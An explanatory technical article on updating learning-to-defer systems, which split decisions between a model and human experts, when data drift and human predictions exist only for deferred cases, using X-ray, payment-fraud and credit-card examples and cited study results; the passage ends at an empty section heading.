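# Updating human-AI deferral systems as data drifts, when only deferred cases carry human predictions

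## How a deferral system is trained and what it records in use

Learning to defer divides decisions between a machine-learning model and a human expert. Developers train the model together with a deferral rule, which decides case by case whether the model or the expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. The deferral rule takes a patient's X-ray as input and assigns the case to the model or a radiologist. The model outputs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", while the radiologist can also check the patient's medical records, which the model never gets. The hope is that the pair makes fewer mistakes than either would alone, and that the radiologist has less to read.

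Hospitals have started to test arrangements like this. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women who had routine mammograms between 2022 and 2024. The researchers compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which exams that an AI system rated low-risk counted as normal and radiologists read only the rest. Radiologists' workload fell by more than 60% and cancer detection rose by over 15%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Sorting exams by the AI's risk rating is simpler than learning to defer, where the rule also depends on what the radiologists are good and bad at. CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) built with Google Research, is closer to learning to defer because it learns when to rely on an imaging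 model and when to hand the image to a clinician.

### Origins

In rejection learning, which Chow studied from 1957 on, a model abstains when it is not confident enough and incurs a fixed penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who handles the cases the model rejects. Suppose a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, and the doctor is even worse. Rejection learning would still pass those patients to the doctor, when the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the expert's loss on the case and named the result learning to defer. They also proved that the two objectives coincide when the expert's loss is the same on every case, so rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer.

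Madras and colleagues ran experiments on data about criminal defendants and insurance patients. Each simulated expert was a separately trained neural network that received one extra piece of information. On the defendant data, the expert erred in 24% of cases, against 29% for the baseline model. To imitate an inconsistent human, they then flipped the expert's answers with 30% probability for defendants below the average age. The trained system deferred less often on these younger defendants and more often on the older ones, and the best versions outperformed both the expert alone and the model alone.

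Most of the early experiments simulated the human expert with a program, which, unlike a hospital's radiologists, can give a prediction for every case for free.

### The loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Write $x$ for the features of a case (the X-ray), $y$ for the true label, $m$ for the human prediction and $h(x)$ for the model's answer. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model keeps it. The system's 0-1 loss is then

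$$L_{0-1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the error rate of the whole system, counting the model's mistakes on kept cases and the expert's mistakes on deferred ones. Developers can add a penalty for using the expert's time.

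The best possible model picks the most probable label given $x$. The best deferral rule is to defer exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on a case with these features, and the right side is the best model's chance. For example, if 80% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, a model that sees only the X-ray can be right at most 80% of the time, by answering "pneumonia". If a radiologist who also reads the medical records is right 90% of the time on these X-rays, the case should go to the radiologist. If the radiologist is right only 70% of the time, the model should keep it. The rule doesn't use overall accuracy, so a radiologist who is worse than the model on average can still be the better choice for some kinds of X-ray.

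### A loss that training can use

Neither probability is known in advance, so the system has to learn from data how they compare. Minimising the 0-1 loss is impractical with gradient-based training because the loss is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1. Training therefore usually minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions as minimising the 0-1 loss.

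Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. A network for $K$ diagnoses gets $K+1$ outputs, and the usual softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1. Call the share of the true label $s_y(x)$ and the share of deferral $s_\perp(x)$. For one training case the surrogate loss is

$$-\log s_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log s_\perp(x).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers, which falls as the share of the correct diagnosis rises. The second term falls as the share for deferral rises, but only on cases where the expert was right. Since the shares add up to 1, raising one of these shares leaves less for the other. Once trained, the system defers whenever the deferral output is at least as large as every diagnosis output.

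The X-ray example shows why this works. Over many patients with the same features, "pneumonia" has a weight of 0.8, "no pneumonia" 0.2 and deferral 0.9, because the radiologist is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights, which gives 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. The system defers because deferral has the largest share. If the radiologist is right only 70% of the time, the shares become 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and the model makes the prediction. Both decisions match the best rule. A surrogate with this property is called consistent, and Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent for any number of classes.

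The guarantee assumes that the network can represent any function. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) recounts a later finding by Mozannar and others that when developers restrict the model to a limited family of functions, minimising this surrogate can miss an error-free combination of model and rule even if the family contains one.

The gain was largest when training data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, their system reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for a method that trains one network to classify and another to predict when the expert is right. With the full training set, and averaged over experts of differing skill, the advantage was about one percentage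 point.

### Where the human prediction enters

The factor $\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}$ is the part of the surrogate that causes problems later. Computing it requires both the true label and the human prediction for the same case, so the training data must consist of triples $(x,y,m)$. The expert's exact answer doesn't matter, only whether it was right. If $m$ is missing, the model can still learn to diagnose from the first term, but the second term can't be computed. Omitting the second term gives the same loss as if the expert had answered and been wrong.

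Training with more experts requires more human predictions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard loss for several experts. The loss has one such term for each expert, and the training set holds every expert's prediction on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag tried filling in missing human predictions with a model's estimates. They took half of the CIFAR-10 test images, for which crowd workers' answers exist, and trained a small model to predict when an average worker errs. They then used its estimates for the 50,000 training images that had true labels but no human predictions. The resulting system was right on 96.29% of images, against 95.09% for the rival method with separate confidence estimates. However, they had chosen the annotated images at random. A deferral system in use gets its human predictions from the cases that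 were hard for it, and for that reason Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that this approach fails on such records.

Training in stages also reduces the number of human predictions needed. Developers first fit the model on pairs $(x,y)$, which are usually plentiful, and then fit only the deferral rule on the smaller set of triples. The drawback is that the model no longer adapts to the expert's weaknesses. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) proved a bound on the worst-case loss from training this way. The bound shrinks as the model's family of functions becomes richer relative to the rule's, which is fairly reassuring for large neural networks. Other methods are designed for missing annotations. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one by Nguyen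 and colleagues that uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the model.

All of this depends on keeping the human prediction $m$ separate from the true label $y$. In the X-ray example, $m$ is the radiologist's reading, and $y$ comes from a laboratory test or the later course of the illness. The distinction is less clear in other settings, such as hate-speech moderation, where Charusaie and colleagues point out that the "true" label can be a majority vote of several people. Some systems treat a single expert's answer as the truth. The expert's accuracy is then 100% by assumption, so the best rule as written above would defer every case unless it also included a penalty for using the expert's time.

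### What the operator sees after deployment

Before deployment, developers can pay experts to label a complete training set. Afterwards, the expert sees only deferred cases, so nobody knows what the expert would have predicted on the cases the model kept. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, compare this to a drug trial, where each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the other outcome is never observed. Label censoring means that human predictions, true labels or both are missing on kept cases because of the system's own deferral decisions. How much is missing depends mainly on where the true labels come from.

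In the mildest case, the true outcome becomes known whether or not the system consults an expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that can buy an expert's forecast, for example of tomorrow's temperature. The temperature becomes known either way, but the expert's forecast does only if the system paid for it.

The problem is worse when the expert is the only source of labels. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that answers users' questions. If the system accepts the model's answer, it never receives feedback on whether the answer was correct. If it defers, an expert who is assumed to be always right supplies the correct answer after a delay.

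Dang and colleagues assume bandit feedback, where the system gets the outcome of only the action it chose, not of the alternatives. If a classifier answers "cat", for example, the feedback shows only whether "cat" was correct. A wrong answer leaves nine possible labels when there are ten classes but reveals the correct label when there are only two, so this restriction matters most for tasks with many classes.

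| Source of feedback | On a kept case | On a deferred case | New evidence about the model's accuracy | New evidence about the expert's accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that arrive for every case | True label | True label and human prediction | All cases | Deferred cases only | Montreuil and colleagues |
| Labels that only the expert supplies | Nothing | Expert's answer, taken as the true label | Deferred cases only | None, because perfection is assumed | Saketos and colleagues |
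| Right-or-wrong signal for the chosen answer | Whether the model was right | Whether the expert was right | Kept cases only | Deferred cases only | Dang and colleagues |

A case the model keeps provides no evidence about the expert under any of these arrangements. The arrangements differ much more in what they reveal about the model. When labels come only from the expert, the system has no record of the model's errors on the cases it keeps.

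Real records can have more gaps than the table shows. Leitão and colleagues give the example of online purchases, where fraud is discovered only if the payment goes through. This problem, called selective labels, means that outcomes can be missing even when they seem to be recorded for every case.

The first two rows also assume that the operator can run the model on deferred cases and store its answers. Palomba and colleagues note that this may be costly, or that an owner may not want to share those answers with an outside auditor. In either situation, each case has only one available answer, the model's or the expert's. Palomba and colleagues show that the model and the expert can still be compared at the deferral threshold if true labels exist on both sides. Cases just past the threshold should resemble those just short of it, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold estimates the gain or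 loss from deferring there, but not for cases further away.

Papers on systems that learn from such feedback usually report regret, the total extra loss compared with a stated benchmark policy. Dang and colleagues use the single scoring rule that would have performed best in hindsight as their benchmark. Saketos and colleagues use the best policy that could be chosen if the language model's reliability at each confidence level were already known. If regret grows with the square root of the number of cases, it increases tenfold between 10,000 and a million cases, so the average regret per case falls tenfold.

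A system can have low regret against a fixed rule and still perform badly after the data change, because the fixed rule may perform badly too. Regret is used in proofs and simulations, but operators usually can't compute it from their own records because it includes the losses from answers that nobody requested.

### Three kinds of drift

Leitão and colleagues list several reasons why a deferral system needs updating, including new trends in the data, fraudsters who react to the detector, and experts who learn or change their minds. These affect different parts of the best deferral rule.

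Input drift is a change over time in which cases arrive. For example, a hospital might open a clinic for older patients, so that its X-rays show more scarring from past illness. For any particular kind of X-ray, each diagnosis is as likely to be correct as before, and so is the radiologist's reading. The best rule therefore stays the same, because neither of the accuracies it depends on has changed. The new mix of cases does change the overall error rate and the share of cases that go to the radiologist. However, a model that saw few scarred lungs in training probably has poor estimates for them, so the learned rule can fail on these patients.

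Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for cases with the same features. For example, fraudsters might learn to imitate a kind of purchase that used to be safe. A model trained on older data will keep approving those purchases and become less accurate on them. The expert's accuracy can change too, because it is measured against the same changed labels. An analyst who has heard of the new trick may be as accurate as before, but one who hasn't will make the same mistake as the model. Concept drift can therefore change both sides of the comparison between model and expert, possibly by different amounts.

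Expert drift is a change in how accurate an expert is on the same kind of case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who interpreted mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly called healthy, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Specificity doesn't fully measure accuracy, however, because a reader who raises more false alarms may also miss fewer cancers.

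In Mou and colleagues' analysis, expert drift changes only the expert's side of the best rule, because the diagnosis is as hard as before. In the earlier X-ray example, the model is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 90%. If fatigue lowers the radiologist's accuracy to 75% by late morning, the best rule switches from deferring these cases to letting the model keep them. The radiologist then stops reading them, so the hospital's records can't show whether the radiologist's accuracy on them returned to 90% after lunch.

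## Why a payment-fraud system cannot be retrained on its own records

Suppose a model scores every online purchase for fraud and decides most of them alone. Fraud analysts see only about 5%, the ones that are hardest for the model. The developers trained this system with a method called learning to defer, using old purchases that all came with an analyst's prediction. A year later, fraudsters have changed their methods, and the developers want to run the same training on recent records. They can't, because the method needs a human prediction for every purchase, as Leitão and colleagues point out, and the system has collected none for about 95% of purchases since launch.

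The developers also cannot safely use the other 5% of purchases to fill in the missing analyst predictions, because analysts received only the hard cases. This would be valid if the system had assigned purchases at random, but Leitão and colleagues note that random assignment is rare because deferring the model's least certain cases works much better.

Developers who retrain anyway have three options, all flawed. They can train on every purchase and leave out the human term where it is missing, but the loss then counts the analysts as wrong on every purchase the model kept, so the new rule keeps those purchases again. They can train only on the deferred purchases, which have complete data but include hardly any ordinary purchases. Or they can refit the model on every purchase with a known outcome and fit only the deferral rule on the deferred ones. This is probably the most sensible option,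 but the rule must then extrapolate from the hardest 5% of purchases to the rest.

### Two worlds with the same records

A better training method wouldn't solve this. Suppose a payment system handles 100,000 payments a month, of which the model decides 95,000 and defers 5,000 to analysts. Then a new pattern appears in 2,000 payments a month, and the model decides them all itself because it is confident about them. To make the developers' task easier, assume for now that they eventually learn the true label of every payment. They can then see that the model was right on only 60% of the payments with the new pattern, which means 800 errors a month.

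Whether those payments should go to analysts depends on how accurately analysts would judge them. In world A, analysts have heard of the trick and would usually spot it. In world B, the trick fools them, and they would do no better than chance.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' accuracy on the new pattern | 90% | 50% |
| Errors if the model keeps the 2,000 payments | 800 | 800 |
| Errors if analysts decide them | 200 | 1,000 |
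| Effect of deferring them | 600 fewer errors | 200 more errors |
| Human predictions for them in the records | None | None |

Everything else is the same in both worlds. Treating payments as independent, and with $r(x)=1$ again meaning that a payment goes to an analyst, the probability of a month's records is

$$\prod_{i} P(x_i,y_i)\;\times\prod_{i:\,r(x_i)=1} P(m_i\mid x_i,y_i).$$

The first product covers the payments that arrived and their true labels. The analysts' accuracy enters only through the second product, which covers deferred payments, and none of those belongs to the new pattern. Every possible set of records therefore has the same probability in world A as in world B. Because a training method uses only the records, it can't produce different rules in A and B except by luck, even with ten years of such records. A rule that keeps the new pattern makes 600 avoidable errors a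 month in world A, and a rule that defers it makes 200 a month in world B.

The developers now have 2,000 labelled examples of the new pattern and should retrain the model on them. Retraining would probably help, but unless it made the model nearly perfect, it wouldn't settle who should decide these payments. If the retrained model reached 75% accuracy, it would make 500 errors. Deferring would still save 300 errors in world A, but would now add 500 in world B.

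Deferring three quarters of the payments in the new pattern limits avoidable errors to 150 a month in either world, though it gives the analysts 1,500 payments on top of their usual 5,000. It also shows which world the system is in, because the analysts' answers on the new pattern start to appear in the records. After only 20 such payments, the analysts should have about 18 right answers in world A and 10 in world B. Some systems use random review for this reason.

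### Each update shapes the next records

An update can correct a deferral rule that overestimates the analysts' accuracy on some kind of payment, because the rule defers those payments and the analysts get many of them wrong. If the rule underestimates their accuracy, the model keeps the payments and no analyst sees one, so the next update starts from the same mistaken estimate. In the example, wrongly deferring the new pattern causes 200 errors a month until the true labels arrive, while wrongly keeping it causes 600 errors every month, or 7,200 a year. This is a reason to defer too many payments rather than too few after a suspected change, as far as the analysts have time.

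People also react to the system. Leitão and colleagues note that analysts may change their behaviour in response to a new way of assigning cases. Fraudsters have an obvious reason to look for purchases that the model approves on its own.

In performative prediction, a model changes the population it makes predictions about. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, studied a lender in this setting that retrains its model only on the applicants it accepted. Their setting has no human expert, but the gaps in the data arise in the same way, because each model determines which labels the next one learns from.

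They prove that retraining on accepted cases can go as wrong as the model's parameters allow, even if the population never changes. In their example, every applicant would repay, and a large group makes up 90% of applicants and a small group 10%. The model has a single weight, between 0 and some maximum. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one. When the model is trained on everyone's labels, the best weight is 0, which gives all applicants a 50% chance and accepts them. A lender that starts with any higher weight accepts only the small group, sees that all of them repay, and retrains to the maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model now gives the large group a 0.7% chance of repaying. The lender then rejects everyone in that group, so it never collects the records that would show the mistake. The example is contrived, since a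 model with one more parameter could have predicted that everybody repays, but it rules out any general guarantee for retraining on accepted cases.

As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants. The lender uses the real outcomes of the people it accepted. For each rejected applicant, it estimates a range for the chance of repayment and trains using roughly the least favourable value. The range is based on the assumption that similar applicants have similar chances, with a constant limiting how fast the chance can change as applicants become less alike. In a simulation of 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants each, this came closer than the rival methods to a model retrained with everyone's labels. A rival that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than retraining on the latest accepted applicants.

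However, the lender can't learn the constant from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed it was known in their main experiments, and in another experiment they estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. Errors of up to 50% in the constant made no visible difference to the final loss in their simulation. This is encouraging, but the simulated chances of repayment were fairly smooth.

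Pessimism has a further drawback in a deferral system. Suppose the developers know only that the analysts' accuracy on the new pattern is between 50% and 90%. A worst-case rule would assume 50%, which is below the model's 60%, and leave the payments with the model. In world A this is the expensive mistake, and later records can't correct it because only deferred payments carry analysts' predictions.

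### A model trained for part of the job

Joint training lets the model specialise in the purchases it will keep. But Leitão and colleagues point out that the model may be useless on the purchases it defers, because its answers there don't count towards the system's loss. It would then be unable to replace the analysts when they are away, or to advise them usefully on those purchases.

How serious this problem is depends on the training method. In Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, the ordinary classification term still covers deferred cases, so a large network can learn to answer them reasonably well. I expect more trouble with a small model, or with a loss that leaves out the model's answers on deferred cases.

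This matters for updates because drift can change whether analysts or the model should handle a payment. Suppose analysts become less accurate on a kind of payment they have always handled. The developers test the existing model on those payments and find that it is right 60% of the time, against 70% for the analysts, so they keep deferring them. A model trained properly on the same payments might reach 80%. The developers could discover this from the true labels of the deferred payments, but only by training a new model instead of testing the old one.

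### Declined payments

The example so far has assumed that every true label arrives. In real payment systems, no one learns whether a declined payment was fraud, a problem known as selective labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), which discusses fraudulent applications for bank accounts, warns that counting every rejection as a confirmed fraud biases the evaluation. The measured false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the bank rejects, would always be zero because every rejected applicant would be labeled fraudulent.

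In the two-worlds example, suppose the model approves 1,500 of the 2,000 new payments and declines 500. Of the approved payments, 500 turn out to be fraud, so the developers can count 1,000 right decisions and 500 wrong ones. Nobody can check how many of the declined payments were fraud. The model's accuracy on the new pattern could therefore be anywhere from 50%, if none were, to 75%, if all were. The 60% assumed earlier is correct only if exactly 200 of the declined payments were fraud.

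Deferred payments have the same gap, because nobody learns whether an analyst was right to decline a payment. The only mistakes that come to light are approved frauds, so an analyst who declined every payment would have no recorded mistakes. Even the 5,000 payments with human predictions are therefore incomplete training data. Leitão and colleagues conclude that learning to defer can't deal with selective labels without extra assumptions or a different approach.

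### Learning when some labels never arrive

A standard statistical correction gives more weight to labelled cases that were unlikely to get a label. A payment that had a one-in-ten chance of approval counts ten times, to represent itself and nine similar payments that the bank declined. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) object in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that some cases have no chance of getting a label. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released defendants to represent them. A payment model with a fixed threshold is an extreme case, because it either always or never approves payments with the same features.

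De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting experts where they agree. Their method trains a model to predict the human decision and, where the model predicts near-unanimous rejection, takes the rejection as the true label. They tested it on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff choose which reports to investigate. On the real records it made no difference to overall performance, probably because staff rarely screened out calls with high confidence. It helped on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the researchers had set the outcomes so that confident rejections were correct. Drift makes the assumption riskier, because if analysts all decline a kind of purchase that was once dangerous but is now safe, the method will keep labelling it as fraud.

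Disagreement between experts can help too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) considers cases assigned at random to people who differ in strictness, so a loan one officer refuses might have gone to another who would have approved it. Suppose one analyst approves 80% of payments, and approved frauds make up 10% of all the payments they see. The 20% declined could be all honest or all fraudulent, so the true share of fraud lies between 10% and 30%. A colleague approves only 60%, but approved frauds make up 15% of all the payments they see, so the range is 15% to 55%. Since both analysts' payments come from the same pool, the true share must lie between 15% and 30%.

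Producing an exact figure instead of a range requires strong assumptions about how the decision-makers use information that is missing from the data. Chen and colleagues therefore also train classifiers for the worst case within the range. They tested this on 10,459 loans with known repayment records, using the decisions of ten simulated loan officers to hide the outcomes of rejected loans. Worst-case training did better than training on the approved loans alone, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on information missing from the data. The approach uses disagreement among decision-makers, and there is none for payments that the model keeps, because one model decides them all with one threshold.

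Missing labels also make it hard to test a new model before launch. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls that a microlending company could use repayment data to check a new model's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers. It could not check the loans that the model would have approved but an officer refused, because those loans were never made. If a new payment model would approve 1,000 payments that the current system declined, it could make anywhere from 1,000 fewer errors on them than the current system to 1,000 more.

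D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges with a randomised trial of two live systems, such as loan officers with and without AI advice. Both groups of applicants have the same underlying share of defaulters, so this unknown share cancels out when the researchers compare error rates. The trial also narrows the range for a model that has never gone live, but doesn't reduce it to a single value. Developers can run a new model on old cases, but they can't find out how an officer would have decided an old case under different conditions.

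A more direct approach is to ask experts what would have happened. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. In 1,429 cases, doctors limited treatment or the patient had another fatal complication, so nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give very different predictions for the uncertain ones. Moving Shen and colleagues' own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on patients with known outcomes.

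An analyst who reviews a kept payment afterwards supplies the missing human prediction, provided the analyst doesn't already know the outcome. If a payment was declined, its true label is missing, and the analyst can only guess at it.

### What the developers can still work out

If true labels are available, developers can use the records to compare the analysts with the model on deferred payments. They run the model on those payments and subtract its accuracy from the analysts'. Palomba and colleagues show that this difference, multiplied by the share of cases deferred, equals the system's gain in accuracy over the model alone. With 5% of payments deferred, a 20-point lead for the analysts adds only one point to overall accuracy, so a large change in the analysts' performance can have little effect on overall accuracy.

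In experiments where the model kept 90% of cases, human annotators were about 30 points more accurate than the model on deferred hate-speech posts. On galaxy photographs, there was no reliable difference. The comparison also works for subgroups. On chest X-rays, deferring clearly improved accuracy for male patients, while the gain for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance.

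When the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, developers can still decide which way to move the deferral threshold by comparing the model's and analysts' accuracy at that point. If accuracy jumps up where the analysts take over, the system should defer slightly more. On artificial data, Palomba and colleagues found that the human was 36 points less accurate than the model at the threshold when the model kept 20% of cases, and 49 points more accurate when it kept 60%. Overall accuracy peaked in between, as expected. On real data, most of the estimated accuracy differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero, partly because the test sets were small.

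The method also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. This might not hold if, for example, analysts try harder on a payment because they know it was difficult for the model. Fraudsters who work out how the system scores payments might also keep theirs just short of review. Palomba and colleagues suggest checking whether the number of cases jumps at the threshold, which could expose such manipulation. Declined payments are also a problem because their true labels are missing on both sides of the threshold.

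None of this helps with the new pattern, because the model is confident about those payments and they lie far from the threshold. Analysts can be equally good at borderline payments in worlds A and B, so the estimate at the threshold is the same in both. Applying that estimate to the new pattern would require what Palomba and colleagues call an extreme assumption, that deferral brings the same gain everywhere.

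They consider using two thresholds more promising. For example, two similar teams of analysts could work with the same model but different thresholds, so that one team also receives payments that the model would not defer to the other. Under further assumptions about how accuracy varies with the score, the developers can then estimate the gain from deferring payments that score between the two thresholds. The teams would have to work in the same period, or drift could distort the comparison. Payments below the lower threshold would still reach neither team, and they could easily include a pattern that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

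## Card payments, with prompt reviews of alerts and late labels for the rest

Credit-card companies nearly meet the generous assumption in the two-worlds example, that every payment eventually gets a true label. Cardholders dispute charges they didn't make, and after a while the company can count everything else as genuine. Until then, it knows the true labels only of payments that its model flagged and its staff checked. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied how to keep a fraud model up to date under these conditions in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), and believed they were the first to do so. They extended the work in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017).

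### A day of operation

When a payment request arrives, the terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and a few handwritten rules deny the most blatant frauds. Denied payments never get a true label, which is the selective-labels problem again. The company authorises the rest, and a classifier then scores them for fraud. An alert therefore comes too late to stop the payment that triggered it, but it can stop the next fraud on the same card.

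Investigators can check perhaps 100 cards a day, so the classifier picks the ones with the riskiest payments. The investigators phone each cardholder about the purchase and record it as fraudulent or genuine. They usually go through the card's other recent payments too, so one call can produce several labels. If they find fraud, they block the card. At the end of the day the company retrains the classifier, and the new version picks the next day's alerts.

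That leaves about 160,000 payments a day with no label yet. A payment is labeled as fraud if it is disputed, or as genuine if a fixed wait passes without a dispute. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues set the wait at seven days in most experiments and 15 days in others.

Both figures look short today. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the delays for payments that Ant International handled in April and May 2026. Of the frauds known by late October, 66% had come to light within 30 days and 94% within 90. A system with a 15-day wait would have put at least a third of these frauds into its training data as genuine payments, unless an investigator had caught them first. Some companies, however, now get more labels immediately. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, newer systems can text cardholders about very risky payments, though careless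 use could damage customers' trust in the company.

### Why the two kinds of label don't mix well

The late labels cover nearly every authorised payment but are always at least a week old. The labels from reviewed alerts are recent, but there are few of them and they cover only payments the model selected. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for estimates of a model's performance, which lag when labels are only delayed but are biased when the model selects which cases get labelled.

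The obvious approach is to train one classifier on all the labels pooled together. In the 2015 experiments, the pool held 700 reviewed alerts from the past week and about 2.6 million older payments. The classifier was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Since only about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, each tree trained on all the frauds in the pool and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments.

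Suppose, for a rough calculation, that 60% of the reviewed alerts were right, which gives 420 frauds and 280 false alarms. The older payments contain about 4,900 frauds, so only 8% of the frauds in each tree's sample are recent. Each tree draws about 5,300 genuine payments out of 2.6 million, so on average it gets less than one of the 280 false alarms. These are the genuine payments that the model has just mistaken for fraud, and probably the ones it could learn most from.

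### Two classifiers and an average

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed keeping the labels apart. Every day, the company trains one classifier on reviewed alerts only and another on late labels only. Each gives every new payment $x$ a probability of fraud, $P_{\text{review}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{late}}(x)$. The system combines them as

$$P(x)=w\,P_{\text{review}}(x)+(1-w)\,P_{\text{late}}(x),$$

with $w=0.5$, and sends the payments with the highest combined scores to the investigators. The 700 reviewed alerts now have as much influence on the score as the 2.6 million older payments.

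In 2017 the researchers tried adjusting $w$ daily according to how well each classifier had done the day before, but none of their schemes beat the equal-weight average. Even picking the best weight for each day in hindsight improved the results only minimally.

The average can miss a completely new scam. Investigators can review so few of the payments that only combined scores very close to 1 lead to an alert. If the late-label classifier gives a payment from the new scam a 30% chance of being fraud, the combined score can't exceed 0.65, even if the other classifier gives it 100%. Investigators would probably not learn of the scam until cardholders complained and the late labels came in.

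### What separate training gained

The 2017 study used 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders. They date from September 2013 to January 2014 and from August 2014 to May 2015, although the paper describes them as spanning three years. Because the payments were old, all their labels were known. The researchers replayed them day by day and revealed each label only when a live system would have received it. Each method chose its own alerts and so learned from its own set of reviews.

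The main measure was alert precision, the share of alerted payments that were fraudulent. These are the 2017 results with a seven-day wait:

| Training data | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 50% | 57% |
| Reviewed alerts and late labels, pooled | 54% | 61% |
| Every recent label, with no delay (impossible in practice) | 58% | 63% |
| Reviewed alerts only | 73% | 73% |
| Two classifiers, averaged | 75% | 77% |

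The 2015 study found smaller gains over pooling, from 56% to 70% on the 2013 data and from 56% to 66% on a few weeks of 2014. The results are more modest when counted by card instead of by payment, because thieves often use a stolen card several times. In the 2017 study, 100 phone checks a day uncovered 35 to 37 defrauded cards with separate training and 22 to 25 with pooling, a difference of about 12 cards a day.

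Most of the gain came from the reviewed alerts. A classifier trained on them alone did far better than one that received every label immediately, so late labels can't be the only problem with pooled training. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest that a model ranks risky payments better when it is trained on risky payments. A classifier trained on all traffic mostly learns to recognise ordinary purchases, which would not be on the list of alerts anyway.

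But the reviewed alerts are a poor guide to the other payments. If you pick one fraud and one genuine payment at random, the classifier with immediate labels gives the fraud the higher score 96% of the time. The figure is 87% to 89% for the classifier trained only on reviews and 94% for the averaged pair.

The replay may overstate how well the methods that use recent labels work. In real life, a card is blocked once investigators find fraud on it, but the replay left later frauds on the same card in the data. The researchers hid the card number from the classifiers to limit this problem. Other details, such as the customer's average spending, could still have made the repeat frauds easier to spot.

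### How well it followed drift

To see how much the payments were changing, the researchers also ran a classifier they never updated. In the 2014–15 data, with late labels arriving after 15 days, it found 23 defrauded cards per 100 checks. Daily retraining on late labels raised this only to 24. Retraining with immediate labels gave 31, and the averaged pair reached 38. Fraud may have been changing too fast for two-week-old labels to help much.

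They also created sudden drift by joining months that didn't belong together. The 2015 study did this three times, with these results for alert precision before and after the join:

| Months joined | Two classifiers, averaged | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013, then August 2014 | 60% → 71% | 33% → 57% |
| October 2013, then September 2014 | 79% → 59% | 76% → 39% |
| November 2013, then August 2014 | 77% → 68% | 64% → 55% |

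Separate training was ahead of pooled training in every month. The evidence that it also *adapts* better is weaker and comes mostly from the October join, after which pooled training lost 37 points and separate training lost 20. Both lost about nine points after the November join and improved after the September join.

The 2017 study joined months of data in ten streams. After the change, the averaged pair lost 7.7% of its card precision, while a classifier trained on late labels alone lost 12.5%. This shows that recent reviews help, but it doesn't compare separate training with pooling. Joining months also changes the customers, their purchases and the fraudsters' methods at once, so none of these tests can separate input drift from concept drift.

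### Correcting for the choice of alerts

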